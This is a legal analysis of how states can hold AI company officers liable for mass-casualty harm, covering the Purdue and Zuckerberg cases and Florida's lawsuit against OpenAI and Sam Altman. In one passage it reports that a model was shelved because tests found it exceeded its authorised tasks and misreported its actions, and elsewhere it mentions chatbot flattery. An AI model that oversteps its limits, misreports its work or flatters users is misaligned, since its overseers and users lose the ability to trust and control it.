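# Holding AI company officers to a duty of care for mass-casualty harm: the legal basis for state action

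## Company liability, officer liability and the degrees of fault

The law treats a company as a person, separate from the people who run it. A company can be tried and made to pay damages, and its debts and crimes do not automatically become theirs. When an artificial intelligence (AI) model contributes to many deaths, a state may therefore have a case against the company that built the model, the officers who decided how long to test it and when to release it, or both. An officer is a senior executive with authority over the company's decisions, such as the chief executive. A director sits on the board, and one person may be both. States have established ways of acting against companies. The law is much less settled on what they must prove to hold an officer liable, and most of it comes from food, opioids, fires, nuclear power and aircraft rather than from AI.

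A company can act only through people, so courts attribute the conduct of employees to it. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), which Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* summarises, prosecutors charged both a railroad and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts do not attribute the company's offence to its officers in the same way, so the railroad's president would have been guilty only if he had done something wrong himself.

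A company can be at fault even when no individual is. Martin Petrin, a corporate law scholar, notes in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (2026) that some American courts combine what different employees did or knew and treat the total as the company's state of mind. If engineers know that a model is dangerous and executives know that it is about to be released, the company may be treated as knowing both, though no individual does. Petrin wants the law to go further and place duties directly on the company, leaving managers' personal fault a marginal role, because harm from autonomous systems is hard to trace to any discrete human act. That reasoning is persuasive for an unforeseen output in the middle of a long automated task, but less so for the decision to release a model, which somebody makes on a particular day.

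### What a state adds to a private lawsuit

Bereaved families can sue for compensation, and courts have begun to let such claims proceed. In a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida found that Character Technologies, Google and Alphabet had created a foreseeable risk by releasing a chatbot and so owed a duty to take precautions. Petrin records that the parties then settled. Private cases often end in settlements that pay the plaintiffs without a judgment on who made which decisions.

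A state can also prosecute, and neither the company nor its insurer can serve an officer's prison sentence. It can sue for civil penalties, which are fines that a court imposes without a criminal conviction, often without proof that any particular customer lost money. It can ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before anyone dies. A state's attorney general also usually supervises its charities, which matters here because the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has a board committee that oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI, including its commercial arm.

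A prosecutor must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the state normally needs to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. An injunction, which governs future conduct, often requires no proof of a guilty mind.

### How a developer decides to release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable, and statutes usually define such models by the computing power used to train them. Most companies that build them use a safety framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest public account of these steps.

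Staff first run automated tests on the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can ask for slower and costlier work, such as having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour or running studies in a biology laboratory. It then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Such a model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a second report sets out how well they work. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, and can do so without the group. The board may reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) also says the board's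 Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European law, still refers to those rules for sign-off. It adds that the company documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. A prosecutor can use these records as evidence of the information the decision-makers had.

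OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company has also called its original 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

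Other developers have set similar thresholds, but their commitments vary in strength. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a comparable threshold for chemical and biological weapons and requires published risk reports, but it is voluntary, and the company declines to promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations if competitors do not. An earlier, stricter version included a commitment to pause development if adequate protections were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. The index also urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That change might well make releases safer, but it would also make personal liability harder to establish, since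 the framework currently places the decision with one person.

Releasing a model is a choice, and executives sometimes decide against it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out the following month, after tests found that it tended to exceed its authorised tasks and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything regarding safety (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

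### The release example

An invented case, the release example, makes the legal distinctions easier to see. A developer's safety team asks for six weeks to test whether a new model helps people make a pathogen. With the request goes a memo warning that a shorter test cannot rule this out. The chief executive allows one week. The company releases the model, and a user whom it helped kills 60 people in another state. What the chief executive knew comes in three versions:

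- The warned chief executive read the memo and kept the release date.
- The uninformed chief executive saw only a line in a launch schedule. The memo stopped at a middle manager, because the company had no reporting line that would have carried it further.
- The misled chief executive heard from a subordinate, at the end of the week, that the model had passed its tests. It had not.

Mass-casualty harm means death or serious injury to many people. Sixty deaths qualify, but laws and company policies set different thresholds. The toll exceeds the threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is 50 deaths from a single incident. It is far below the threshold for "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. A defence lawyer would probably cite the higher figure.

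### What state of mind the state must prove

Every rule that might reach the chief executive has to settle what she must have known or thought. The possible answers form a ladder.

| Degree of fault | What the state must prove about the officer | What would count in the release example |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | Nothing about her state of mind | The release broke a statute |
| Negligence | She failed to take due care, the care a reasonable person in her position would take | A reasonable chief executive would have waited, or would have had a way to hear the warning |
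| Criminal negligence | She departed grossly from due care and should have seen a serious risk, but did not | Her failure to ask about pathogen tests was far outside what careful executives do |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk | She understood the memo and released the model anyway |
| Knowledge | She was aware of the facts that make the conduct wrongful | She knew that the tests were unfinished |

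Most of this vocabulary comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that has force only where a state enacts it. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show the Code's influence. Pennsylvania's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, normally requires that a person acted intentionally, knowingly, recklessly or negligently to be guilty of an offence. The Code uses "negligently" to mean a gross deviation from reasonable care, which is criminal negligence, whereas an ordinary lapse is enough in a civil lawsuit. Some states extend recklessness to people who fail to see a risk that would be obvious to any reasonable person.

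Whether an officer acted knowingly depends on whether the statute requires knowledge of a result or of an existing fact. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person knowingly causes a result only if she is practically certain that it will follow. No version of the chief executive was practically certain that anyone would die. But a person knows an existing fact under the Code if she is aware of a high probability of it and does not actually believe the contrary. The warned chief executive knew that the tests were incomplete, so she could be liable under a statute against knowingly releasing an untested model, but not under one against knowingly causing death. The high-probability rule also covers some executives who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. It does not cover the misled chief executive, who believed that the model had passed.

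A homicide case against the warned chief executive would probably be fought over recklessness, and the precedents are not encouraging for prosecutors. Indiana charged Ford, but not its executives, with reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto car killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the fuel-tank defect and put cost first, but the jury acquitted the company. Just Security compares this with *People v. Knoller*, a California case in which a jury convicted a woman of murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, and there had been about thirty earlier incidents. One memo about one model is weaker evidence than that, but it would describe the very danger that killed people, and the chief executive could have taken the obvious precaution of allowing five more weeks.

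Negligence is judged by what careful developers do rather than by the chief executive's state of mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is useful evidence of this, because the company writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. If this is normal practice in the industry, a chief executive who releases a model on an inconclusive test has fallen below the standard, whether or not she read the memo. The misled chief executive has a better defence, because she relied on a report from someone competent to make it. A court would ask whether one week should have made her suspicious.

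When a criminal statute does not say which degree of fault applies, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least recklessness. It allows liability without fault for offences outside the Code only where the legislature's purpose to impose it "plainly appears". In a state with these rules, a legislature that wants to punish careless officers therefore has to say so in the statute.

### What link to the wrongful act the state must prove

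Besides fault, liability requires a connection between the officer and the violation, which the law defines in two main ways. Under the participation rule, officers are liable for wrongs that they personally commit, direct or join in, but not merely for holding office. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer who had the power to prevent a violation of certain health and safety statutes can be liable without having taken part in it or known of it. Such violations are public-welfare offences, which a state can prove without showing a guilty mind.

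An officer's liability depends as much on which wrong she took part in as on how she took part. The killer in the release example committed murder, and the chief executive took no part in it. To convict her as his accomplice, a prosecutor would have to show that she meant the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts such cases with Backpage, a website whose executives were convicted after the company had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderators. Nothing similar happens in the release example, so the state has to argue that the release was itself a wrong and that she was personally responsible for it.

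Distance from the event also tends to protect people higher up in a company. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

Omissions are harder still to prosecute. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a failure to act is criminal only if the statute defining the offence expressly criminalises it or another law imposes a duty to act. A prosecutor would therefore rather charge the uninformed chief executive with approving the release, which is an act, than with failing to set up a reporting line.

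Knowing participation and a duty of due care differ in how much fault they require and how closely the officer must be linked to the wrongful conduct. Knowing participation means taking part in conduct, ordering it or approving it while aware of the facts that make it wrongful, so it requires both high fault and a close link. A duty of due care requires less fault, and if the law applies it to everything an officer has power over, a looser link is also enough. Mixed cases are common. A chief executive who approves a release without reading the file on it takes part carelessly. A chief operating officer who learns from a memo why a launch would be wrongful, and could stop it but stays silent, has full knowledge but may not have taken part.

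A law that changes only one of the two requirements, participation or knowledge, leaves a gap. If a statute accepts negligence but still requires participation, a chief executive can designate someone else to sign off releases, as OpenAI's framework permits, and may escape liability. If it reaches everyone with power to prevent the harm but still requires knowledge, she is safest from liability if she never learns of the danger.

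### Duties to the public and duties to the company

The last distinction is whom the officer has wronged. Criminal statutes and negligence law protect outsiders, such as the 60 people killed. Corporate law imposes separate duties that directors and officers owe to the company itself. One is the oversight duty, which requires them to set up systems for reporting serious risks and to pay attention to the reports.

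The uninformed chief executive seems to have clearly breached the oversight duty, since the company had no channel for escalating the memo. But the claim for that breach belongs to the company. Shareholders may bring it on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company, and the victims' families receive nothing. The standard is also lenient. In Delaware, whose corporate law Petrin describes, managers are essentially safe from liability unless they "utterly" failed to put controls in place or "consciously" failed to monitor them.

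Duties to the company and duties to outsiders affect each other. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, argues that successful lawsuits by outsiders can act as red flags, and that a board that carries on as before after such a lawsuit breaches its duty to the company. The influence is weaker in the other direction: proof that an officer neglected the company's reporting systems may help to show carelessness, but a state that wants to punish her for the deaths still needs a law that made her answerable to the people who died.

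## Opioids and social media: when executives answer for taking part

Judges created the participation rule, and most American states word it similarly. In *Wicks v. Milzoco Builders* (1983), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that an officer is liable for her company's wrong only if she "specifically directed the particular act to be done or participated, or cooperated therein". The rule developed in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud, but states have also relied on it when suing under consumer protection statutes. In two disputes with opposite results, much depended on what "the particular act" was.

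### Purdue's directors and the savings cards

Purdue Pharma, owned by members of the Sackler family, made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. In 2007 the company and three executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug, and Purdue admitted that its staff had deceived doctors for six years about how addictive it was. Seven Sacklers, as directors, voted for the plea and for a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. In the judgment, Purdue promised Massachusetts and other states to stop deceptive marketing and to stop promoting opioids to doctors who seemed to be overprescribing.

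Massachusetts later sued, alleging that little had changed. It named Purdue and seventeen individuals: eight Sacklers, five outside directors, three successive chief executives and one other senior employee. The state claimed that they had engaged in unfair and deceptive practices under its consumer protection law and had created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as public health. Opioids had killed 2,155 people in the state in 2016.

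The Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order*, which Judge Janet Sanders issued in October 2019, records the state's allegations against each person. The state alleged that Richard Sackler pressed staff for higher sales and dismissed their concerns that patients were becoming addicted or dying. It alleged that John Stewart, chief executive until 2013, told sales staff to promote the drugs for moderate pain after the federal regulator had removed that use from the label, and that his successor, Mark Timney, set up call centres to reach doctors whose hospitals had banned sales visits.

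The case against the directors was less specific, because the state mostly described what the board had done collectively. So Sanders concentrated on one programme, savings cards that gave patients a financial incentive to stay on OxyContin longer. Stewart presented the programme to the board in 2008. In 2009 the board heard that promotional materials, including the cards, were causing compliance problems, but it kept approving them until at least 2013.

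The directors replied that they had only voted for the policies and that other people had carried them out. Sanders rejected this argument because in Massachusetts an officer takes part in a wrong by "directing, controlling, approving, or ratifying" it, so a vote can be enough. She added that the 2007 settlements, in which the defendants had promised to watch for deception, had given them a "heightened, affirmative duty to be on notice" of it.

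Sanders ruled only that a Massachusetts court had authority over defendants who lived elsewhere. For that purpose, she took the state's allegations as true and left the proof to a trial. She also described the alleged conduct as "knowing and purposeful, not merely negligent", so the decision is weak support for suing a director who was only careless.

No trial followed. Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 and was trying to halt more than 2,000 lawsuits. The Sacklers supported this, complaining that the Massachusetts suit "became a template for scores of counties, municipalities and states", according to Claims Journal's *Purdue's Sacklers Get Closer to an Opioid Trial in Massachusetts* (2019). *Purdue's Sackler Family Must Face Opioid Suits in New York* (Dolmetsch, 2019) reported that a New York judge had already refused to dismiss a similar suit by 58 counties and two dozen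 cities. In 2024 the US Supreme Court, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have shielded the family from lawsuits, even by people who had not agreed to it. A bankruptcy judge approved a replacement in November 2025, under which the family is to pay roughly $6.5 billion over fifteen years. The Sacklers admitted no wrongdoing, and no court decided whether any of them was personally at fault. Suing them by name brought in a great deal of money but set no precedent on what a director must have done or known to be held liable.

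### Zuckerberg and the claims of concealment

The social media litigation did produce a ruling on the rule itself. Hundreds of suits before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, accuse Meta, Google, ByteDance and Snap of designing their platforms to foster compulsive use by children. In 25 of them, individual users also sued Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, alleging that he had fraudulently or negligently concealed the dangers. They did not sue him over the products' design.

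Rogers first considered whether Zuckerberg was liable for his own silence. She held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg’s Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024) that silence is actionable only if the person had a duty to disclose, which usually arises from a transaction or a relationship of trust. The plaintiffs argued that Zuckerberg owed them this duty because he knew more than they did, had told the public only some of the facts, and was famous as the voice of Meta. But none of them had dealt with him personally, and Rogers was unwilling to impose a duty to disclose on everyone the public recognises. She let them amend their complaint to argue that he had taken part in Meta's concealment.

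At a hearing in July 2024, the judge gave the plaintiffs some reason for hope. She remarked that many chief executives are hands-off but that "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them", Atkins (2024) reported in *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*. But she dismissed the claims against him in November.

ZwillGen's *FTC Take Note* (2024), a law firm's account of the decision, explains Rogers's reasons. The plaintiffs relied on Zuckerberg's control of Meta, but she thought that liability on that basis would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation". They also relied on his knowledge of the risks, but on their theory he could be liable for failing to publish any unfavourable internal report he received. They also cited decisions he had made himself, such as stopping a ban in 2020 on camera filters that imitate plastic surgery,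 which almost two dozen experts favoured, according to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook, Instagram*. Rogers did not accept that refusing a safety proposal amounted to ordering anyone to hide information, and the plaintiffs could not identify any time he had given such an order. She allowed that internal documents might yet reveal "a more active participation".

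Zuckerberg's decision to block the filter ban was at least as direct an act as a vote by Purdue's board, but it did not make him liable because it was not part of the wrong the plaintiffs sued over. In the Purdue case, the savings cards were the deceptive practice that Massachusetts alleged, so whoever approved them had taken part in it. If the 25 plaintiffs had sued Zuckerberg for negligent design, his decision on the filters would have been a plausible act of participation. But they would also have faced Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for publishing what their users post. Rogers had already held that it covers most of the design features the states attacked, as Goldman (2025) records in *Recapping Three Social Media Addiction Opinions from Fall*.

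Procedure also helps explain the different results. A plaintiff who alleges fraud in federal court must set out the "who, what, when, where, and how" from the start, while Sanders was willing to accept allegations about the board as a whole. Massachusetts also quoted from hundreds of Purdue's internal documents in its complaint. State attorneys general can often demand records before they sue, which families usually cannot. That may be a state's most useful advantage when a claim depends on who approved what.

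The November ruling does not bind state courts, and it left the claims against Meta in place. Attorneys general have mostly focused on the company. Massachusetts sued Meta on the same two theories from its Purdue case, deception and public nuisance, and Goldman notes that a state judge let the case proceed in October 2024. New Mexico's child safety suit originally named Zuckerberg too, but it went to trial in 2026 against Meta alone. Bloomberg Law's *No Corporate Veil in Suit Against Meta’s Zuckerberg* (2022) reported that the District of Columbia's attorney general sued him personally in May 2022 over users' data, under a consumer protection statute.

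Such statutes can reach further than the common law. Under the federal statute, an individual is liable if he took part in a deceptive practice or "had authority to control" it, and also knew of the deception, was recklessly indifferent to it or deliberately avoided the truth. ZwillGen calls this test very similar to the one Rogers applied. The federal test looks wider, because an officer with authority over a practice can be liable without taking part in it. A state whose statute follows the federal model could use it against an officer who knew of a deception and let it continue.

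### Approval, inaction and carelessness

Rogers had to apply the law of thirteen states, and Zuckerberg's lawyers collected the states' wordings in *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Personal Injury Plaintiffs' Corporate-Officer Liability Claims* (2024). They chose quotations that suited their client, but the differences between the states are still informative. Sanders used the Massachusetts wording below.

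| State | Judgment | When an officer is liable | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | *Wicks v. Milzoco Builders* (1983) | She "specifically directed" the act, participated or cooperated | Standing by is not enough |
| Massachusetts | *Townsends v. Beaupre* (1999) | She took part by "directing, controlling, approving, or ratifying" the act | Signing off counts, even afterwards |
| Maryland | *Tedrow v. Deskin* (1972) | She was "a participant in the wrongful act" | The court was discussing a company's negligence |
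| Texas | *Barclay v. Johnson* (1985) | She was "knowingly participating" in the act | Knowledge is part of the wording |
| Texas | *N.S. Sportswear v. State* (1991) | She participated, or "had knowledge of and assented to" the conduct | Informed consent can replace action |

An officer who orders a wrongful act takes part in it under every state's law. An officer who approves it almost certainly does too, although in a state that requires specific direction she would argue that she merely failed to object. Setting a policy counts as taking part if the policy is itself wrongful, as Massachusetts alleged of the savings cards, but setting the company's general priorities does not, even if they made the wrongful act more likely.

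Officers are usually not personally liable for merely failing to act. Pennsylvania's courts hold them liable for misfeasance, which is doing something badly, but not for "mere nonfeasance", which is not doing what one should. Courts elsewhere have dismissed claims against officers who attended the relevant meetings or received an email about the wrongdoing. But in Texas, an officer who knows of the wrong and assents to it may be liable, and a Wisconsin judgment also mentions assent. An earlier settlement or court order may also require officers to be vigilant, as happened at Purdue, which makes it much harder for them to pass off approval as a failure to act. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), writing for practitioners in *Corporate Governance 2026*, add that officers may be personally liable if they "completely neglect their supervisory duties". That is a safer description of their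 duty to their own company than of their duty to outsiders.

The law is less settled on whether carelessness is enough. Zuckerberg's lawyers argued that an officer must have done something affirmative or consciously wrong, and they could cite a federal court in Texas that read the cases as requiring "conscious wrongdoing". They also quoted *Wicks*, where the Pennsylvania court said it was not enough to allege that an officer "should have known the consequences" of the company's act. That remark probably concerns officers who stood by rather than those who gave the order. The Texas judgment in *Barclay* also establishes only that knowing participation is enough, not that it is required.

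The participation rule is better read as linking the officer to the wrong, while the wrong itself determines the degree of fault required. An officer who joins in a fraud must have a fraudulent state of mind, but one who personally directs a negligent act need only have been negligent. *Tedrow* fits this reading. Even a negligence claim requires an act by the officer, however, and the negligent concealment claim against Zuckerberg failed for the same reason as the fraud claim.

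### The rule applied to the release example

A state suing over the 60 deaths would do best to define the wrong as releasing the model without adequate testing. Every wording in the table would then cover the warned chief executive, because she read the memo, refused the extra five weeks and kept the release date. Her lawyers would compare her refusal with Zuckerberg's rejection of safety proposals, but the comparison is poor because her refusal set the terms of the release that the state calls negligent. The state would still have to prove that the release was negligent and that it caused the deaths despite the killer's own crime.

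If the state instead accused the company of misleading the public about the model's safety, the same evidence would be much weaker. Reading an alarming memo and not publishing it is close to what Rogers found insufficient. The state would need proof that the chief executive wrote, ordered or approved a misleading statement. The same issue may also matter to Florida's claim against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

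The uninformed chief executive is the hard case. Approving the launch schedule is an act, so under wording like Maryland's the state could argue that she participated carelessly by approving a frontier model without asking about pathogen tests. In Texas she would reply that she did not know the facts that made the release wrongful. If another executive had authority to sign off and she only saw the date, she may not have participated at all, and the missing reporting line is nonfeasance. A federal appeals court once warned that loose rules would endanger any officer who "fails to maintain an almost total ignorance" of the company's products. The participation rule avoids that result, but it also protects an officer whose ignorance is the problem. Closing that gap would take a rule based on the officer's power to prevent the harm, such as the one courts developed for food safety.

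The misled chief executive took part in the release as fully as the warned one, so her liability depends on whether she was at fault. If she reasonably relied on the false report, the claim against her fails in Maryland as well as in Texas.

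## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the case in a Highlands County court against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors had already read the conversations between OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and Phoenix Ikner, a student accused of killing two men and wounding six other people at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida complains of concealment, as did the users who sued Mark Zuckerberg, but it also challenges the product's release. It alleges that Altman personally refused his safety staff more time for testing.

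The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts, or separate legal claims. The first four are brought under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer protection statute.

| Count | Claim | Conduct alleged | Against Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair practices | Offering a dangerous product without adequate testing, age checks or warnings | Yes |
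| II | Unconscionable practices | Take-it-or-leave-it terms for a product that harms its users | Yes |
| III | Deceptive practices | Claims that ChatGPT is safe, reliable and properly tested | Yes |
| IV | Unfair practices (children's data) | Collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent | Yes |
| V | Negligence | Careless design, testing and warnings | Yes |
| VI | Gross negligence | Conscious disregard for life and safety | Yes |
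| VII | Strict liability (design defect) | A product less safe than ordinary users expect | Yes |
| VIII | Strict liability (failure to warn) | No warning that ChatGPT might suggest violence or self-harm | Yes |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Assurances that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | No |
| X | Public nuisance | Harm to public health and safety across Florida | Yes |

Florida alleges in most of these counts that the defendants "knew or should have known" of the danger, so it could win them without proving what Altman actually knew. The two strict liability counts require even less fault. But strict liability normally falls on the businesses that make and sell a product, and Florida does not explain why it should extend to one of their executives.

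### What Altman is supposed to have done

Some of the allegations about Altman would fit almost any chief executive. Florida alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful conduct, which is nearly the wording of the Massachusetts participation rule. Uthmeier told reporters that the state had named Altman because he was "very central" to pushing some of those features, according to GDN Online.

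Florida also alleges that OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. According to the state, OpenAI learned that Google planned to release a model that spring and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. The state says that GPT-4o, which handled text, images and sound, needed months of testing but got one week. When safety staff demanded more time, Altman allegedly "personally overruled them". OpenAI's Preparedness team later conceded that the process had been "squeezed".

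Florida alleges two other incidents, both involving safety reviews. In December 2022, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. In 2023, he told OpenAI's president that, according to legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review, and the general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If true, these incidents show that Altman knew the review process and was willing to bypass it. They are better evidence that he wronged the company than that he wronged the public, because Florida does not connect either incident to anyone's injury.

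The complaint also has pages on Altman's earlier businesses and his brief dismissal in 2023. Courts generally don't let a party use someone's past misconduct to prove that he acted the same way again, so a jury would probably never hear most of this.

The evidence behind the specific allegations is thin so far. Florida pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief", and it relies heavily on a *New Yorker* article and on testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. It names no witness and cites no document for the claim that Altman overruled his staff. The footnote after that claim supports a different allegation, an employee's complaint that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Massachusetts, by contrast, had hundreds of Purdue's internal documents when it sued the Sacklers. Florida will need OpenAI's records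 of the GPT-4o decision, which it can demand if the case against Altman survives.

### Florida's tests for personal liability

Florida's complaint does not include the test for holding an officer personally liable, but the state's appeal courts have set one out. Under *White v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2005), a negligence case against a store manager, an officer is liable only if she owed the injured person a duty and was actively negligent herself. General administrative responsibility for the activity is not enough. This is the stricter form of the participation rule on the link between the officer and the harm, but it requires only ordinary carelessness, so a Florida officer cannot defend a negligence claim by saying that she did not consciously do wrong.

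The GPT-4o allegation meets this test, if Florida can prove it, because refusing a request for more testing and going ahead with the launch is an act that Altman allegedly carried out himself. The claim that he "personally directed" safety policies looks more like administrative responsibility. His choice of features could qualify if the state tied him to particular ones. The state criticises ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and its tendency to flatter users, but attributes both to the defendants as a group.

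For the consumer protection counts, *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) requires a plaintiff to allege that the individual participated directly in the improper dealings. But the Act requires Florida's courts to give great weight to federal interpretations of the equivalent federal statute, and some federal judges in Florida have accepted the wider federal test, under which authority to control a practice can replace participation. Uthmeier could therefore argue that Altman had authority over ChatGPT's marketing and knew it was misleading, though alleging direct participation would be safer.

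Penalties under the Act require a "willful" violation, which the Act defines as one where the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida could therefore fine an officer who took part in the conduct and was only careless about whether it was unfair or deceptive. The maximum is $10,000 per violation, and a case can involve many violations. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as a 'public nuisance'*. That is $5,000 per violation, half of Florida's maximum.

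Count I is the strongest of the four against Altman because Florida lists offering a product "without adequate safety testing" among the unfair practices. Count III is weaker. Florida quotes Altman promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but that is a boast about ability, and he made it after the university shooting. Florida does not quote him making the false statement that would matter most, that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. He could answer, as Zuckerberg did, that he is not liable for everything his company says or omits. Nothing specific links him to the children's data in count IV.

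The Act also does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, a limit that matters most in this case for mass-casualty harm. Florida can still use the Act to seek penalties and court orders over unsafe releases, but it has to rely on the common-law counts to recover damages for people who died. Even under those counts, a claim for a death normally belongs to the dead person's estate, on behalf of the family. Florida says that its attorney general may bring common-law claims whenever the public interest requires, and that OpenAI and Altman owed a duty of care to the state itself. OpenAI will surely contest both points.

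### The move to federal court and the request to halt new models

For the first three months, the parties disputed which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court on 2 July, arguing that count IV depends on a federal children's privacy law. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. In September Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to state court, holding that state consumer protection claims do not fall within her jurisdiction merely because they rest on a breach of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

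Altman has not accepted that any court in Florida has jurisdiction over him. Every federal filing included a footnote that he "is not making a general appearance", which Tom's Hardware noted preserves his right to seek dismissal on that ground. Purdue's directors raised the same objection in Massachusetts and lost because the judge found enough allegations that they had personally approved the marketing there. Florida may therefore need the GPT-4o allegation to establish jurisdiction as well as personal liability, but the allegation is less suited to establishing jurisdiction because Altman's decision concerned a worldwide launch, not Florida specifically.

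On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. He wants the court to bar them from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval, from letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT, and from describing it as safe. He also seeks limits on collecting children's data, on humanlike language and on features that prolong conversations. He wrote that OpenAI admits it offers a service "without fully knowing how it works" (quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

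Uthmeier argues that because the Act authorises injunctions, he need only show that he is likely to win, not that the harm would be irreparable, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. He relies heavily on statements by OpenAI's own leaders. Altman told the UN Security Council that month that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans will keep control of them. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had warned of "a meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly. These remarks are useful for an order about future models, but they are weak evidence of negligence in 2024 because they show what OpenAI's leaders believed more than two years after the GPT-4o tests.

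OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. In response to the motion, it said that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry. The reach of an injunction is also a problem, because one issued under the Act is "effective throughout the state", whereas OpenAI develops its models elsewhere, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI models* noted. No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December 2026.

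If the court grants even part of the requested injunction, Altman would be personally bound by an order about safety, much as Purdue's directors were on notice after the 2007 settlements. If he disobeyed it, he could be held in contempt of court. The state would then have to prove only that he broke the order, which is far easier than proving that a release was negligent.

### The criminal investigation

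Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation separate from the lawsuit. Uthmeier announced the investigation, which concerns whether ChatGPT offered Ikner advice on the attack, in April 2026, according to PBS. The Office of Statewide Prosecution is in charge, and the investigation was ongoing when the Florida Attorney General's Office published *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* in June. Prosecutors have not announced charges against OpenAI or Altman.

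In its civil complaint, Florida accuses ChatGPT of having "aided and abetted" killers, but none of the ten counts is for aiding and abetting. A criminal charge of aiding and abetting would be difficult because a chatbot is not an employee whose crime a court can attribute to the company, so prosecutors would have to find a person at OpenAI who intended the shooting to happen. Nobody has suggested that Altman had heard of Ikner. A manslaughter charge would not require that intent, but prosecutors would have to prove extreme carelessness beyond a reasonable doubt. Uthmeier has since called for a new law imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which may mean he doubts existing laws are enough.

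### When the user does the killing

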